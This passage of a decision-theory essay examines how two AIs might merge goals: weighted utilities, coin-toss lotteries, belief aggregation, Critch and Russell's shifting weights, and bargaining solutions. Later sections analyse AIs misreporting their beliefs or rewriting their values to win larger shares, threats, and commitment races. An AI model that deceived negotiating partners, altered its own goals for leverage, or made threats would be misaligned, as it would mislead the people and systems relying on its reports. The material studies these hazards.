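Alternatively, they can make the two goals tie by choosing weights of 94/189 for the paperclip AI and 95/189 for the staple AI, as in the last column of the table. An agent with these weights is indifferent between paperclips, staples and any lottery over them, so its designers can tell it to break the tie with a fair coin. On the graph, the available results form the straight line from (0.95, 0) to (0, 0.94), and these weights give the supporting line that runs along it.

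However, new information can easily remove a tie. If the agent learns before the toss that staples would succeed with probability 0.96, it will pursue staples without tossing the coin. Tossing the coin first avoids this, because an agent that has adopted the paperclip function will make paperclips however easy staples turn out to be.

Sometimes the parties would do better to let new information decide which goal to pursue. Suppose a future survey is equally likely to put the chances of success at 0.99 for paperclips and 0.89 for staples, or the other way round. An agent with equal weights will wait for the survey and pursue the easier goal, which gives each AI a 0.495 chance of success. Tossing a coin before the survey would give each only 0.47. The survey result is as unpredictable as the coin toss, but following it means always pursuing the easier goal. Dai's example therefore requires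 the parties to know beforehand which goal is easier, a condition stated in the original message. It also requires the goals to be all-or-nothing. If each AI got steadily diminishing returns from paperclips or staples, maximizing a weighted sum could give something to both.

### Do the agents have to become irrational?

cousin it, a pseudonymous contributor to the Alignment Forum, argued that a coin removes the need for an irrational agent. Two merging AIs will want a Pareto optimal result, and agents that maximise expected utility can deliver one. If the edge of the available region curves at the point they want, they can build such an agent directly. If it is flat there, they toss coins to decide which such agent to become.

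This answers Dai's claim about the resulting agent, which maximises an ordinary utility function whichever way the coin lands. The original AIs don't need odd preferences either. The paperclip AI ranks guaranteed paperclips first, the coin toss second and guaranteed staples last. The staple AI has the opposite ranking, so the toss is a compromise. Choosing it looks irrational only if you treat the two AIs as one mind before they have agreed to become one, because that mind would be turning down both prizes for a gamble between them.

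Dai was still right that a fixed weighted average of the two functions may not give each party enough reason to join. The parties must add a lottery, or at least a rule for breaking ties, and make the result binding. The loser of the toss would rather fight than help fill the universe with what the other party values, just as country A in Dai's war example would rather invade than accept an unlucky die roll. In a merger, the AIs can hand over their assets before the toss. If they are modifying themselves instead, the loser still has its assets when it learns the result, so something must make it rewrite itself as agreed.

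### Fair chances

Some philosophers and economists think that a group should strictly prefer the coin. The economist Peter Diamond made this objection to Harsanyi in 1967. In the version that *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence* attributes to Diamond and Mark Machina, a parent has one indivisible good and two children. The parent doesn't mind which child gets it but would rather toss a coin than just give it to one of them. *Fairness and risk attitudes* quotes Diamond's phrase "fair shake" for what the toss provides.

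The parent's preference violates the independence axiom of expected utility theory, which says that if you are indifferent between two options, you must remain indifferent when each is mixed, in the same proportion, with a third. The parent is indifferent between giving the good to Ann and giving it to Ben. If each option is mixed half and half with giving it to Ann, the first becomes giving it to Ann for certain and the second becomes a coin toss between Ann and Ben, so the axiom requires the parent to be indifferent between these too. Harsanyi's first premise requires the group's preferences to satisfy independence, among other axioms, so anyone who agrees with the parent can reject the theorem. *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence* proves that even very weak requirements of fairness in people's chances conflict with the axiom. In *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, Epstein and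 Segal (1992) replace some of Harsanyi's axioms and prove a theorem that allows such fairness.

A defender of independence can reply that the outcomes are described incompletely. "Ann gets it after a fair toss" may be better than "Ann gets it because I said so", and if the parent's utility function distinguishes them, preferring the toss doesn't violate independence. The same reply works for AIs that care how they are treated. The staple AI doesn't care about that. It wants the coin toss because 0.47 is more than 0, and it would accept an unfair procedure that guaranteed staples. Diamond's objection is about what a group ought to do, while the AIs' problem is that one of them will leave the deal. A coin solves both problems in Dai's example, but when the parties are unequal, the lottery that keeps everyone in the deal may be far from fair.

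### Multiplying instead of adding

Under the researcher Scott Garrabrant's approach, known as geometric rationality, the group would maximise the product of the parties' expected gains over their disagreement points. Suppose both AIs would get nothing without a deal. Choosing paperclips outright then scores 0.95 × 0 = 0 and choosing staples outright also scores 0, but tossing a fair coin to decide scores 0.475 × 0.47, or about 0.22. An agent that maximises this product strictly prefers the toss, as Dai thought the merged agent needed to.

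*unpacking geometric rationality*, an explanation of Garrabrant's ideas, points out that the product also removes the problem of units. If one party multiplies all its utilities by ten, every option's product becomes ten times larger and the ranking stays the same. Parties with unequal influence can still be weighted by putting exponents on their gains.

The zero points matter more for a product than for a sum. If the two AIs could expect 0.6 and 0.2 from a war, the product is highest when the coin comes up paperclips about 71% of the time. The parties must also rule out any option that leaves one of them worse off than no deal, because the product of two losses is positive. With three or more parties, the zero points are hard to determine if two of them could make a separate deal when the larger agreement failed.

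Giving up independence has another drawback, which *unpacking geometric rationality* illustrates with a couple deciding where to move. In this version, with invented figures, Boston gives the husband a utility of 5 and the wife 2, Atlanta gives them 2 and 4, and San Francisco gives them 10 and 1. Measured from zero, the product of their utilities is 10 for Boston and 8 for Atlanta, so the couple prefers Boston. Now suppose there is an even chance that a job will take them to San Francisco, and they must choose a city in case it doesn't. With Boston as the fallback, their expected utilities are 7.5 and 1.5, and the product is 11.25. With Atlanta, they are 6 and 2.5, and the product is 15. The couple now prefers Atlanta, because the chance of moving to San Francisco already gives the husband so much.

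If the job falls through, the couple must choose between Boston and Atlanta, and Boston again has the higher product. A bookmaker could charge them a fee to change the fallback from Boston to Atlanta before the news and another to change it back afterwards, so they would pay twice and end up where they began. Garrabrant argues that the couple should remember why they chose Atlanta and refuse the second trade. *Geometric UDT* combines the product with Dai's updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses a whole policy in advance and does not reconsider it after each observation. However, it multiplies the gains of competing hypotheses within one agent's beliefs, not those of separate parties.

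Two AIs that adopted the product as their permanent goal would have a severe form of the couple's problem. Suppose the coin has just come up paperclips. Staples now have no chance, so the product is 0, and another toss would raise it to 0.22. The AIs will keep tossing forever unless they count the chance the staple AI already had.

They can avoid this by using the product only to choose the coin's odds, then tossing it once and adopting the winner's function. They could also convert the product into a weighted sum, using the weights of the supporting line at the policy that maximises the product. Those weights are inversely proportional to the parties' gains. With gains of 0.475 and 0.47, they are 94/189 and 95/189, the weights at which paperclips and staples tie.

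## Combining utilities when beliefs differ

The paperclip AI and the staple AI wanted different things but agreed about the odds of getting them. Other pairs will differ on both. Dai's July 2008 message handled this by also averaging the parties' priors, but by September Dai had found a case in which both AIs would refuse such a deal.

### The locked safe

Two AIs find an alien artifact that looks like a safe with a combination lock. According to a plaque, they can try to open it the next day for $1 per combination. Each AI values the contents at 3 utils and the best alternative use of the dollar at 2. Each is 90% sure that it has guessed the right combination, but their priors differ and so do their guesses.

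If the AIs stay separate, each spends a dollar on its own guess and expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 utils. If they merge into a mind that averages their priors, the merged mind gives each guess a probability of 0.45 (ignoring the small chance that each AI gives the other's guess). It expects only 1.35 utils from trying either one, so it spends the money on something else. Both AIs can foresee this, so they refuse to merge.

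Unequal weights don't help. The merged mind will try A's combination only if A's prior has a weight of at least about 0.74, and then B's prior has too little weight for the mind to try B's. Still, the averaged mind has some reason not to try both. The guesses can't both be right, so at least one AI is about to waste a dollar, though each is confident that it will be the other.

### Why no average works

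Economists have shown that the trouble goes well beyond averaging. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, made four assumptions:

1. The group's beliefs depend only on the members' beliefs.
2. The group's values depend only on the members' values.
3. When the members' beliefs agree, the group's beliefs follow them.
4. The group's decisions are always Pareto optimal.

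They proved that only a dictatorial rule for beliefs satisfies all four, meaning that the group takes its probabilities from one member and ignores everyone else's.

Mongin, in *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, started from preferences instead. He assumed that the members and the group all maximise expected utility, that the value of an outcome doesn't depend on the circumstances in which it occurs, and that the group respects unanimous preferences. When two members have different beliefs and genuinely different utility functions, and the group only has to follow strict preferences they share, one member dictates the group's beliefs and values. If the group must also side with a member who has a strict preference while the other is indifferent, no group preference can satisfy all the assumptions.

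Suppose a cake in a closed box is either red or green. Alice thinks it is 90% likely to be red, and Bob thinks it is 90% likely to be green. Somebody offers Alice a gamble that gains her 1 unit of utility if the cake is red and loses her 8 if it is green. She expects to gain 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1, and Bob is unaffected, so the group should accept. If the group gives Alice's utility any weight, it will accept only if its own probability of red is above 8/9. The group should also accept the same gamble for Bob with the colours reversed, but if it gives his utility any weight, it will do so only if its probability of red is below 1/9. It can avoid the contradiction by giving Bob's utility no weight and adopting Alice's beliefs, which makes Alice a dictator. Even if Alice and Bob disagreed by only one percentage point, gambles at closer odds would cause the same conflict.

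Vaguer beliefs only partly solve the problem. Suppose Alice finds any probability of red between 40% and 60% plausible, and Bob any between 55% and 75%. Danan and colleagues showed that a group can give weight to everyone's utility if it uses only probabilities that all the members find plausible, which here are those between 55% and 60%. Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, showed that the problem returns when plausibility comes in degrees. The group must then ignore somebody unless there is a probability that all the members find *most* plausible, and even a slight disagreement about which probability that is will leave somebody ignored.

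Any rule that combines beliefs and values separately must therefore override some unanimous preferences, so theorists must choose between such rules on other grounds. Brandl (2020), in *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism*, defends averaging the members' beliefs and adding their utilities, each scaled to run from 0 to 1. He proves that no other rule both responds in the right direction to the members' preferences and ignores preferences over redundant actions.

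Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, also requires the group to revise its beliefs by Bayes' rule as evidence arrives, and averaging the members' beliefs violates this requirement. Suppose A thinks it 90% likely that a safe contains gold, B thinks it 10% likely, and they then get evidence that is four times as likely if the gold is there. A moves to about 97% and B to about 31%, which average 64%. But a group that started from the average of 50% would move to 80%. Dietrich instead adds up the values but combines the beliefs geometrically. The group multiplies the members' probabilities, each raised to the power of that member's weight, and rescales the results to add up to 1. With equal weights, the group then goes from 50% to 80% whether it combines the beliefs before or after the evidence.

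*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) finds another advantage of the geometric rule. The paper measures each member's welfare by a logarithmic score based on that member's own beliefs. On this measure, a group that averages its members' beliefs can never make every member strictly better off, while a group that combines them geometrically sometimes can.

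But the geometric rule makes Dai's problem worse. Suppose the lock has 1,000 combinations and each AI spreads its remaining 10% evenly over the 999 it did not guess. With equal weights, the geometric rule gives each AI's guess a probability of only about 8%, because the other AI considers that guess so unlikely. The merged mind is then even less willing to spend the dollar than one that averages the probabilities.

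### Building the bet into the policy

Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, solved the problem by keeping each party's beliefs attached to its own utility function. In their setting, two parties acquire a machine to act for both. Each party has its own model of the machine's task, which covers the possible states of the world, how the machine's actions change them, what the machine will observe, and how good each possible history would be. The models must agree only on the possible actions and observations and the number of steps in the task. The machine remembers everything it has seen and done. Both parties know its policy and each other's priors, and each knows that the other knows.

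In one example, a robot will look at Alice and Bob's cake and then give it all to Alice, give it all to Bob, or split it evenly. Each of them gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none, and neither cares about the colour. Alice is 90% sure the cake is red, and Bob is 90% sure it is green. An even split gives them 20 each. If the robot instead gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer this policy, which amounts to a bet on the colour.

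A robot that maximises a fixed weighted sum of Alice's and Bob's utilities can't follow a deal that depends on the cake's colour, because the colour doesn't affect the sum. Let the whole cake be worth 30 to whoever gets it, and half be worth 20. If Alice's weight is *r* and Bob's is 1 − *r*, giving Alice the cake scores 30*r*, giving it to Bob scores 30(1 − *r*), and splitting it scores 20, whatever the colour.

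| Alice's weight | What the robot does | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Gives Bob the cake | 0 | 30 |
| Exactly 1/3 | Splits it or gives it to Bob | At most 20 | At least 20 |
| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | Splits it | 20 | 20 |
| Exactly 2/3 | Splits it or gives it to Alice | At least 20 | At most 20 |
| Above 2/3 | Gives Alice the cake | 30 | 0 |

The robot could use the colour to break a tie. But the only ties are between splitting the cake and giving it all to one particular person, so the other person never gets more than 20.

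Critch and Russell's theorem describes the policies that avoid this loss. It begins with the supporting line from the previous section, which works here too as long as each party's expected utility comes from its own beliefs. A policy is Pareto optimal if and only if, for some non-negative weights, it maximises

*w*₁E₁[*U*₁] + *w*₂E₂[*U*₂]

where E₁ is an expectation by the first party's beliefs and E₂ by the second's.

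Suppose a hidden coin decides what kind of world the machine is in. With probability *w*₁ the world works as Alice believes and the machine should maximise Alice's utility. With probability *w*₂ it works as Bob believes and the machine should maximise Bob's. A policy's expected utility in this imaginary world is exactly the sum above, so the Pareto optimal policies are the ones that are best there. A machine in that world would treat its observations as evidence about the coin. By Bayes' rule, it would multiply each party's weight by the probability that the party's prior gave to those observations.

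If Alice and Bob start with equal weights, a red cake changes Alice's weight to 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's to 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Rescaled, these are 0.9 and 0.1. Giving Alice the cake now scores 27, splitting it scores 20 and giving it to Bob scores 3, so Alice gets it. If the two had been only 60% sure of their colours, the weights after a red cake would be 0.6 and 0.4, and the robot would split it. Splitting is the right choice in that case because the bet would have been worth only 18 to each of them, less than the 20 from splitting.

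The shifts in weight can add up. If Alice's prior gives each of ten observations a probability of 0.6 and Bob's gives each 0.4, weights that start equal end up at about 58 to 1 in Alice's favor. Bob accepted this risk because, by his own prior, he expected his weight to rise. If the parties have the same beliefs, the ratio of their weights never changes, and the rule reduces to the fixed weights of Harsanyi's theorem.

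The same approach works for the safe. The merged mind tries both combinations and gives the contents to whichever AI guessed correctly. Each AI expects 2.7 utils, as it would have on its own, and they also keep whatever they save by merging.

The hidden coin is an odd fiction. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, an earlier version of the same work, points out that it links facts to values, because evidence that Alice was right about the world becomes a reason to do what Alice wants. The paper suggests that to a person whose mind worked this way, the shift toward Alice's values might feel like finding the answer to a moral question.

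### What the minds have to adopt

Alice and Bob's robot is a single machine, so they can install the rule and leave it alone. Two agents that modify each other are still two minds, and giving both the same utility function is not enough.

Suppose both minds adopt the equally weighted sum of the original utilities but keep their own beliefs. Both will want to split the cake whatever its colour, so each party expects 20 when it could have expected 27. They may even fight over the safe if they have only one dollar between them. Each mind wants both parties to do well, but each is 90% sure of its own combination and wants to stop the other from wasting the dollar. Averaging their priors would stop the fight, but it would also bring back the reason to refuse the deal.

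Each mind therefore has to adopt a policy, or a rule that generates one. The rule includes both original priors, both original utility functions, the agreed starting weights and the instruction to shift the weights as evidence arrives.

The minds also see different things, a problem that Critch and Russell's machine doesn't have. If A's mind has seen a red cake and B's hasn't looked yet, A's uses weights of 0.9 and 0.1 while B's still uses 0.5 and 0.5. They are then like the agents who traded trees and statues at different rates and ended up with fewer of both. To avoid this, they can share all their observations or agree beforehand how each will respond to what it alone has seen.

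### Turning beliefs into utilities

One objection is that a common utility function would be enough if the parties first rewrote their disagreement about facts as a disagreement about values. This idea is called "probability as caring". Before a coin toss, an agent that is 90% sure of heads makes the same choices as one that thinks heads and tails are equally likely but cares nine times as much about what happens if the coin lands heads.

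A fixed weighted sum of utilities can reproduce the bet in the cake example. Suppose both parties consider red and green equally likely, but cake is worth 1.8 times as much to Alice if it is red and 0.2 times as much if it is green. A whole red cake is then worth 54 to her and a whole green one 6, so she still expects 27 from the bet and 20 from the split. Bob's utilities are the same with the colours reversed, and the robot maximises the sum of the two functions with equal weights. When the cake is red, giving it to Alice scores 54, splitting it scores 36 + 4 = 40 and giving it to Bob scores 6, so the robot gives it to Alice. By the same arithmetic, it gives a green cake to Bob.

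The method fails when one party assigns an event zero probability, but the agreement can then let the other party decide what happens in that event.

Mongin's paper gives the formal version. The impossibility disappears if the value of an outcome can depend in any way on the circumstances in which it occurs, since the group can then add up its members' functions. But Mongin found this solution unacceptable because a member's choices would then not determine the member's beliefs. In his words, "Bayesianism vanishes at the same time as the paradox." When he added conditions that gave each member definite probabilities again, versions of the impossibility returned, though they needed stronger assumptions.

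For two AIs that only want to sign a treaty, this drawback may be acceptable. They need the combined mind to act well in each party's judgment, and the rewritten utility functions ensure that. But the rewriting doesn't make the agreement any simpler. The new utility function has to cover every possible course of events, including all the evidence that might turn up, so it contains each party's entire prior in another form. The even odds on red and green are also just a device for making choices, not a forecast of the cake's colour.

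### Agreeing for opposite reasons

Another objection is that a bet is not necessarily a good idea just because both parties want it. Mongin (2015; *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, written in 1997) imagines a poor, traditional country that could build a bridge to a fast-growing neighbour. Some of its people want the bridge because they expect foreign goods and techniques to sweep away a way of life they consider backward. The rest treasure the old ways and want the bridge because they expect it to add a little convenience and change nothing else, as their country is too small to interest foreign businessmen. Mongin calls this unanimity spurious and argues that it gives an outside body no reason to build the bridge, since the people's reasons contradict each other.

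Alice and Bob's bet has the same structure. An outsider who thinks red and green equally likely would expect the bet to give them 15 each, compared with 20 each from the split. Whatever probability the outsider uses, the bet yields a total of 30 and the split yields 40. Alice and Bob each expect to gain 7 only because they disagree about the cake, and no single probability would give both of them an expected gain.

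This is a serious objection for a government deciding what is good for its citizens. Two AIs have no such duty to each other, and each will sign if it expects to benefit, given its own beliefs. The objection matters to them later, when the robot opens the box and the loser gets nothing, though it would have had half the cake under the simpler agreement. Critch and Russell note that designing contracts around such bets could make negotiations more successful if the parties are still willing to uphold the contract after the bets are settled.

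Shared beliefs don't always remove the problem if they are vague. Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, describe two politicians, Ann and Bob, who agree only that the probability of some event lies between 20% and 80%. A reform would give Ann 30 if the event happens and −70 if it doesn't, and Bob the reverse. The status quo gives both 0. Ann would expect to gain 10 from the reform if the probability were 80%, and Bob would if it were 20%, so neither is willing to say that the status quo is at least as good as the reform. If society had to respect their shared reluctance, it couldn't say so either, even though the reform gives them a total of −40 whatever happens. Kurata and Nakamura recommend respecting such reluctance only where the parties want the same outcomes. Society must then take account of every combination of the probabilities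 that its members find plausible.

Mongin considered a similar restriction for ordinary preferences, under which unanimity counts only if the members agree on both the probabilities and the utilities behind it. This restriction removes the impossibility, but he still found it unsatisfactory because people who agree on a probability can all be wrong in a way an observer could detect.

### Learning from the disagreement

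In Mongin's example, few of the balls in an urn are white, say 10%. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. Each then estimates the probability that the number of white balls drawn was even. Someone who drew a white ball will estimate 10%, because the other ball was probably black. If both estimate 10%, both drew white balls, so the number was certainly even, but averaging their estimates still gives 10%. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) discusses agreements of this kind, which Mongin and Pivato call "complementary ignorance". The two people can correct the error by sharing their estimates, since each can then work out what the other drew.

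The parties to a merger should do the same before they start betting. According to a theorem by Robert Aumann, two agents can't disagree if they started from the same prior and their current probabilities are common knowledge between them. AIs with a common prior could therefore talk until they agreed and then use fixed weights. Aumann's theorem doesn't cover the AIs at the safe, because Dai gave them different priors. Critch and Russell likewise assume that the parties have already heard each other out and don't want to revise their beliefs further.

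That assumption is doubtful in the safe example. An AI that learns that an equally capable mind is 90% sure of a different combination has some reason to doubt its own. If each lowered its confidence to 45%, neither would spend the dollar even if they stayed separate, and the merged mind would do what both wanted. Dai's example works only if each AI treats the other's confidence as no evidence at all. AIs could do this, but one that knows its prior is an accident of its design might find that hard to justify.

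Talking also gives the parties opportunities to bargain and to lie. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* suggests that Alice might accept a smaller weight in exchange for what Bob has observed, and warns that the parties may have an incentive to misreport their beliefs. Suppose that Alice is 90% sure of red, as before, but Bob is only 60% sure of green, with equal starting weights. If both are honest, the robot gives a red cake to Alice and a green one to Bob, and Bob expects 0.6 × 30 = 18. If Bob instead claims to think both colours equally likely, Alice's weight after a red cake is only 0.9/1.4, or about 0.64, which is below two thirds, so the robot splits a red cake and still gives Bob a green one. Bob then expects 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 30 = 26. To prevent this, a party has to find out what the other believes as well as what it wants.

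## How the parties settle the weights

Critch and Russell's rule shifts the weights as evidence arrives, but the parties still have to agree on the starting weights. Many choices would leave both better off than no deal, and each party prefers those that give its own utility function more weight.

Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units of energy, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. A's utility is the number of units it gets, and B's is the square root of the number it gets. B is therefore risk-averse, meaning it prefers a certain amount to a gamble with the same average. It values 25 units for certain as highly as a 50% chance of all 100. Any split that gives both parties something is better for both than no deal. Maximizing the sum of the two functions with equal weights would leave B with a quarter of a unit.

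### Two bargaining solutions

A bargaining solution is a rule that picks one outcome from every problem of this kind. The best known, which John Nash proposed in 1950, maximises the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point, as Garrabrant's geometric rationality does. Moving a unit from A to B raises the product as long as B's utility grows by a larger percentage than A's falls. In percentage terms, a square root grows half as fast as the number under it, so the two changes balance when A has twice as many units as B. The Nash solution therefore gives A 66.7 units and B 33.3.

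The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of the most it could gain from any deal the other would accept. A could get at most 100 units, and B could get a utility of at most 10. If A gets 61.8 units and B gets 38.2, B's utility is 6.18, and each party has 61.8% of its maximum.

The table shows how A's share changes with the circumstances.

| Situation | A's share, Nash | A's share, Kalai–Smorodinsky |
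|---|---|---|
| As described | 66.7 | 61.8 |
| A can use at most 70 units | 66.7 | 49.7 |
| A can secure 20 units without a deal | 73.3 | 69.4 |
| B rewrites itself to value units linearly | 50 | 50 |

Kıbrıs (2008) explains in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* that both solutions always pick a Pareto optimal outcome, treat the parties alike when their positions are symmetrical, and do not depend on the units or zero points of their utility functions. They differ on what should happen when the options change. Nash assumed that if some options disappear but the chosen one remains, the choice should stay the same. In the second row, A can still use 66.7 units, so the Nash split stays the same. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution reduces A's share because A can no longer get 100.

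Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced Nash's assumption with the requirement that new options never hurt a party if they leave the other party's maximum unchanged. Suppose A finds a way to use all 100 units that also yields a by-product worth 30 units to B. The Nash solution then gives A all 100 units and leaves B with 30 instead of 33.3, although B has lost no options and A's maximum is still 100. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, the parties draw lots between this plan and giving B all 100 units, with odds that leave both expecting more than they did before A found the plan.

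Two AIs could reasonably disagree about which assumption is better. Nash's solution has some support from models of how people haggle. If the parties take turns making offers and are very patient, the equilibrium comes close to the Nash split. But that result depends on their taking turns, and a party that could make one offer and refuse to hear another would do much better.

### From the split to the weights

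Once the parties have chosen a split, they can work out the weights that produce it. When B has 33.3 units, one more would raise B's utility by about 0.087 and lower A's by 1. The weighted sum is at its highest only if the weighted changes cancel out, so one unit of B's utility must count for about 11.5 units of A's, which gives weights of roughly 0.08 for A and 0.92 for B. These weights are so uneven because the two utility functions use different scales. If both ran from 0 to 1, the weights would be 0.46 and 0.54.

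The weights also depend on what the parties could do without a deal. If A can secure 20 units alone and B still gets nothing, the Nash solution gives A those 20 plus two thirds of the other 80, for a total of 73.3. One unit of B's utility now counts for only 10.3 of A's. A has gained 6.7 units from an alternative that it never uses. Both parties therefore have a reason to improve their fallback positions before they negotiate, even at some loss.

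### Changing goals before the talks

B gets the smaller share under the Nash solution because it is risk-averse. If it rewrites itself before the talks so that its utility equals its number of units, the split becomes 50–50. By B's original function, 50 units are worth 7.07 and the earlier 33.3 only 5.77, so B would favor the rewrite before making it. B also gains from the rewrite under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

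Economists have studied this trick as a form of lying. In *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*, Crawford and Varian (1979) considered parties that report their own utility functions. If two parties divide a single good by the Nash solution and can claim any degree of risk aversion, each does best to claim as little as possible, whatever the other claims, so they split the good equally. If only one party is risk-averse, it gets more than it would if both reported honestly, because the other has no risk aversion to understate.

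With several goods, the parties can also lie about which goods they want, and neither has a claim that is best in every case. Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, found that the result can still be reasonable. For a class of solutions that includes Nash's and Kalai and Smorodinsky's, one possible equilibrium gives the parties roughly what they would get if each started with half of everything and traded at market prices. Kıbrıs (2002), in *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining*, extended this to larger groups whose members start with their own goods, but warned that lying can also lead to outcomes that are not Pareto optimal by the parties' true preferences.

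Gómez (2003), in *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility*, also allowed the parties to claim that they enjoy risk. If the parties are too greedy for their claims to be compatible, a coin toss decides who gets everything. Any Pareto optimal split that both parties like at least as much as the coin toss can be an equilibrium. In the example, A could end up with anything from 50 to 75 units. The party that commits first can choose among these splits. If A first binds itself to a suitably risk-loving function, B can get at most 25 units.

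Self-modification makes these tactics harder to counter. Inspecting B's code could expose a lie about its values, but if B has rewritten itself to value units linearly, inspection will confirm that it does. A would also need to know what B valued before the rewrite.

The rewrite also carries a risk for B. When both utility functions are linear and have equal weights, every division of the 100 units ties with every other, and with a coin toss for all 100. The new B is indifferent to the coin toss, but the old B values it at only 5, less than the 5.77 it would get from honest bargaining. B can protect itself by staying slightly risk-averse. If its new utility is its number of units raised to the power 0.99, it still gets almost 50 units and strictly prefers a certain share to a gamble with the same expected number of units.

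### Threats

A party can also improve its position by making the other's fallback worse. Suppose A and B can each secure 20 units alone, and the Nash solution gives A about 52.9. Now A commits to destroying B's 20 units if the talks fail, although A would lose 15 of its own by doing so. Without a deal, A would have 5 units and B none, so the Nash solution now gives A 68.3. The threat gains A more than 15 units, provided that B believes it and gives in.

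Most people would call this extortion and say that B should refuse. B could follow a rule of never conceding more because of a threat, and if A knew that, it would have no reason to make one. But the rule needs a baseline, which is what B would have had without the threat. Suppose B's 20 units depend on a pump that A owns. When A says it will switch off the pump unless it gets a better deal, it may be threatening B or merely declining to do B a favour. The bargaining solutions do not determine which, because they take the disagreement point as given.

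Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, describes how a difference over baselines could lead to war. Two AIs each rewrite themselves to punish anyone who bullies them, and they meet years later. One counts any demand above the Nash solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution as its baseline, so they fight. In the energy example, A would insist on its Nash share of 66.7 and B on its Kalai–Smorodinsky share of 38.2. These shares add up to 104.9, so A and B would fight over less than five units.

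### Commitment races

The AIs in Kokotajlo's story commit themselves before they know enough because committing early gives them an advantage. Kokotajlo considers agents that care only about the consequences of their choices. Such agents act as bullies and cowards, threatening anyone who is likely to give in and giving in to any credible threat. If agent A has already bound itself to accept no less than 99 of 100 units, agent B will take the remaining one. Each therefore wants to commit before it learns what the other has done, even though they would do better if both learned more first.

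The 2026 research agenda of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, describes two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource. Each AI needs time to verify what the other has done. During that delay both may lock in the demand, and then no deal is possible.

Kokotajlo argues that agents may not foresee this, however intelligent they later become, because the pressure to commit first starts early and they may have to commit while they are still unsophisticated. People rarely destroy each other this way, but they cannot bind themselves for life on a whim, as an AI could by altering its code. Kokotajlo holds this view tentatively and is not certain that the problem is big.

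Landis and Schwartzbach (2024), in *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?*, analyse commitments that nobody can revoke and that can depend on what others have committed to. Programs on a blockchain, a shared public ledger, can work this way. In one example, player 2 decides whether to give player 1 a coin, and player 1 can then trigger nuclear annihilation. Without commitments, player 2 keeps the coin because player 1 would never carry out the threat. If player 1 can first commit to triggering annihilation unless it receives the coin, player 2 hands it over.

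Commitments can also respond to each other. A country might declare that it will attack at once if its enemy orders submarines to retaliate after an attack. If the enemy sees this declaration before giving that order, it has to give up its deterrent. Landis and Schwartzbach call a game "Stackelberg resilient" if such commitments, made in any order, leave its equilibria unchanged. Checking for this is computationally intractable in general, but feasible for two-player games in which the players can see every earlier move.

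Whether one party can use commitments to exploit the other depends on the details of the game. Landis and Schwartzbach compare two escrow contracts that hold a buyer's money until a seller delivers. In the first, a program checks whether the seller sent the right item. The seller can commit to sending the wrong one unless the buyer commits to disputing even a correct delivery, which costs the buyer its deposit. The second contract refers contested disputes to an outside arbiter that sometimes makes mistakes, and it resists such attacks.

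### Improving the outcome without agreeing on what is fair

The parties may be able to make failure less harmful even if they cannot agree on a split. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) defines a safe Pareto improvement as a change to a game that is certain to leave every player at least as well off, no matter how they would have played the original.

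In one example, Aliceland and Bobbesia both want an oil-rich desert and leave the decision to representatives. If both send armies to claim it, each country gets −3. If one sends an army and the other only defends its own borders, the first gets 2 and the second gets 0. If both only defend their borders, each gets 1. The countries could agree to let their representatives make only unarmed claims. Two unarmed claims would do no harm and leave each country with 1, but each country tells its representative to treat that outcome as if it were worth −3.

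The representatives now face a game with the same payoffs as before, so they should play it the same way. If they would have gone to war, each country gets 1 instead of −3, and otherwise nothing changes. Neither country has to predict who would have backed down. The argument assumes that players never choose an option that is worse whatever the other player does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. Each country must also make its instruction conditional on the other's, or one could cheat by sending an army.

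Self-modifying agents could do this without representatives, by changing how they value a harmless clash. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes a similar idea called a surrogate goal. An AI designs its successor to care slightly more about a new goal than about the original one, so that anyone threatening the successor will target the new goal. If the threat is carried out, the original goal is unharmed. Unlike B's switch to linear utility, this change is meant to reduce the damage from threats without winning a larger share.

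Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, point out that others would have to see deep into an agent's decision-making to be sure it was following an altered utility function. They propose "token games" instead, in which the players write their moves on paper, reveal them at the same time, and then take the real actions they agreed on in advance for that combination of moves. Others can check afterwards that the players took those actions.

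Later work adds payments. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, start from a game of Chicken in which two players get −9 each if both dare and 3 each if both swerve. If only one dares, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. Player 2 can also concede, which gives 8 to player 1 and 0 to player 2, but player 2 would always rather swerve. If player 2 promises to concede in return for payment, more total utility becomes available. The players can use it to build a token game in which every payoff moves halfway towards 5, so that −9 becomes −2, 1 becomes 3, 3 becomes 4, and 5 stays the same. In tests on randomly generated games, payments made safe Pareto improvements much more common and more valuable.

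*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies programs that read each other's code and first work out what would happen if they followed their original strategies. If the result would be wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement, they switch to it. Under certain assumptions about what the players believe, each player will want to use a program that guarantees it at least its lowest payoff among the Pareto optimal outcomes. This guarantee helps most when fighting is worse than surrender. In the division of 100 units, the guaranteed payoff is zero, because giving everything to the other party is Pareto optimal.

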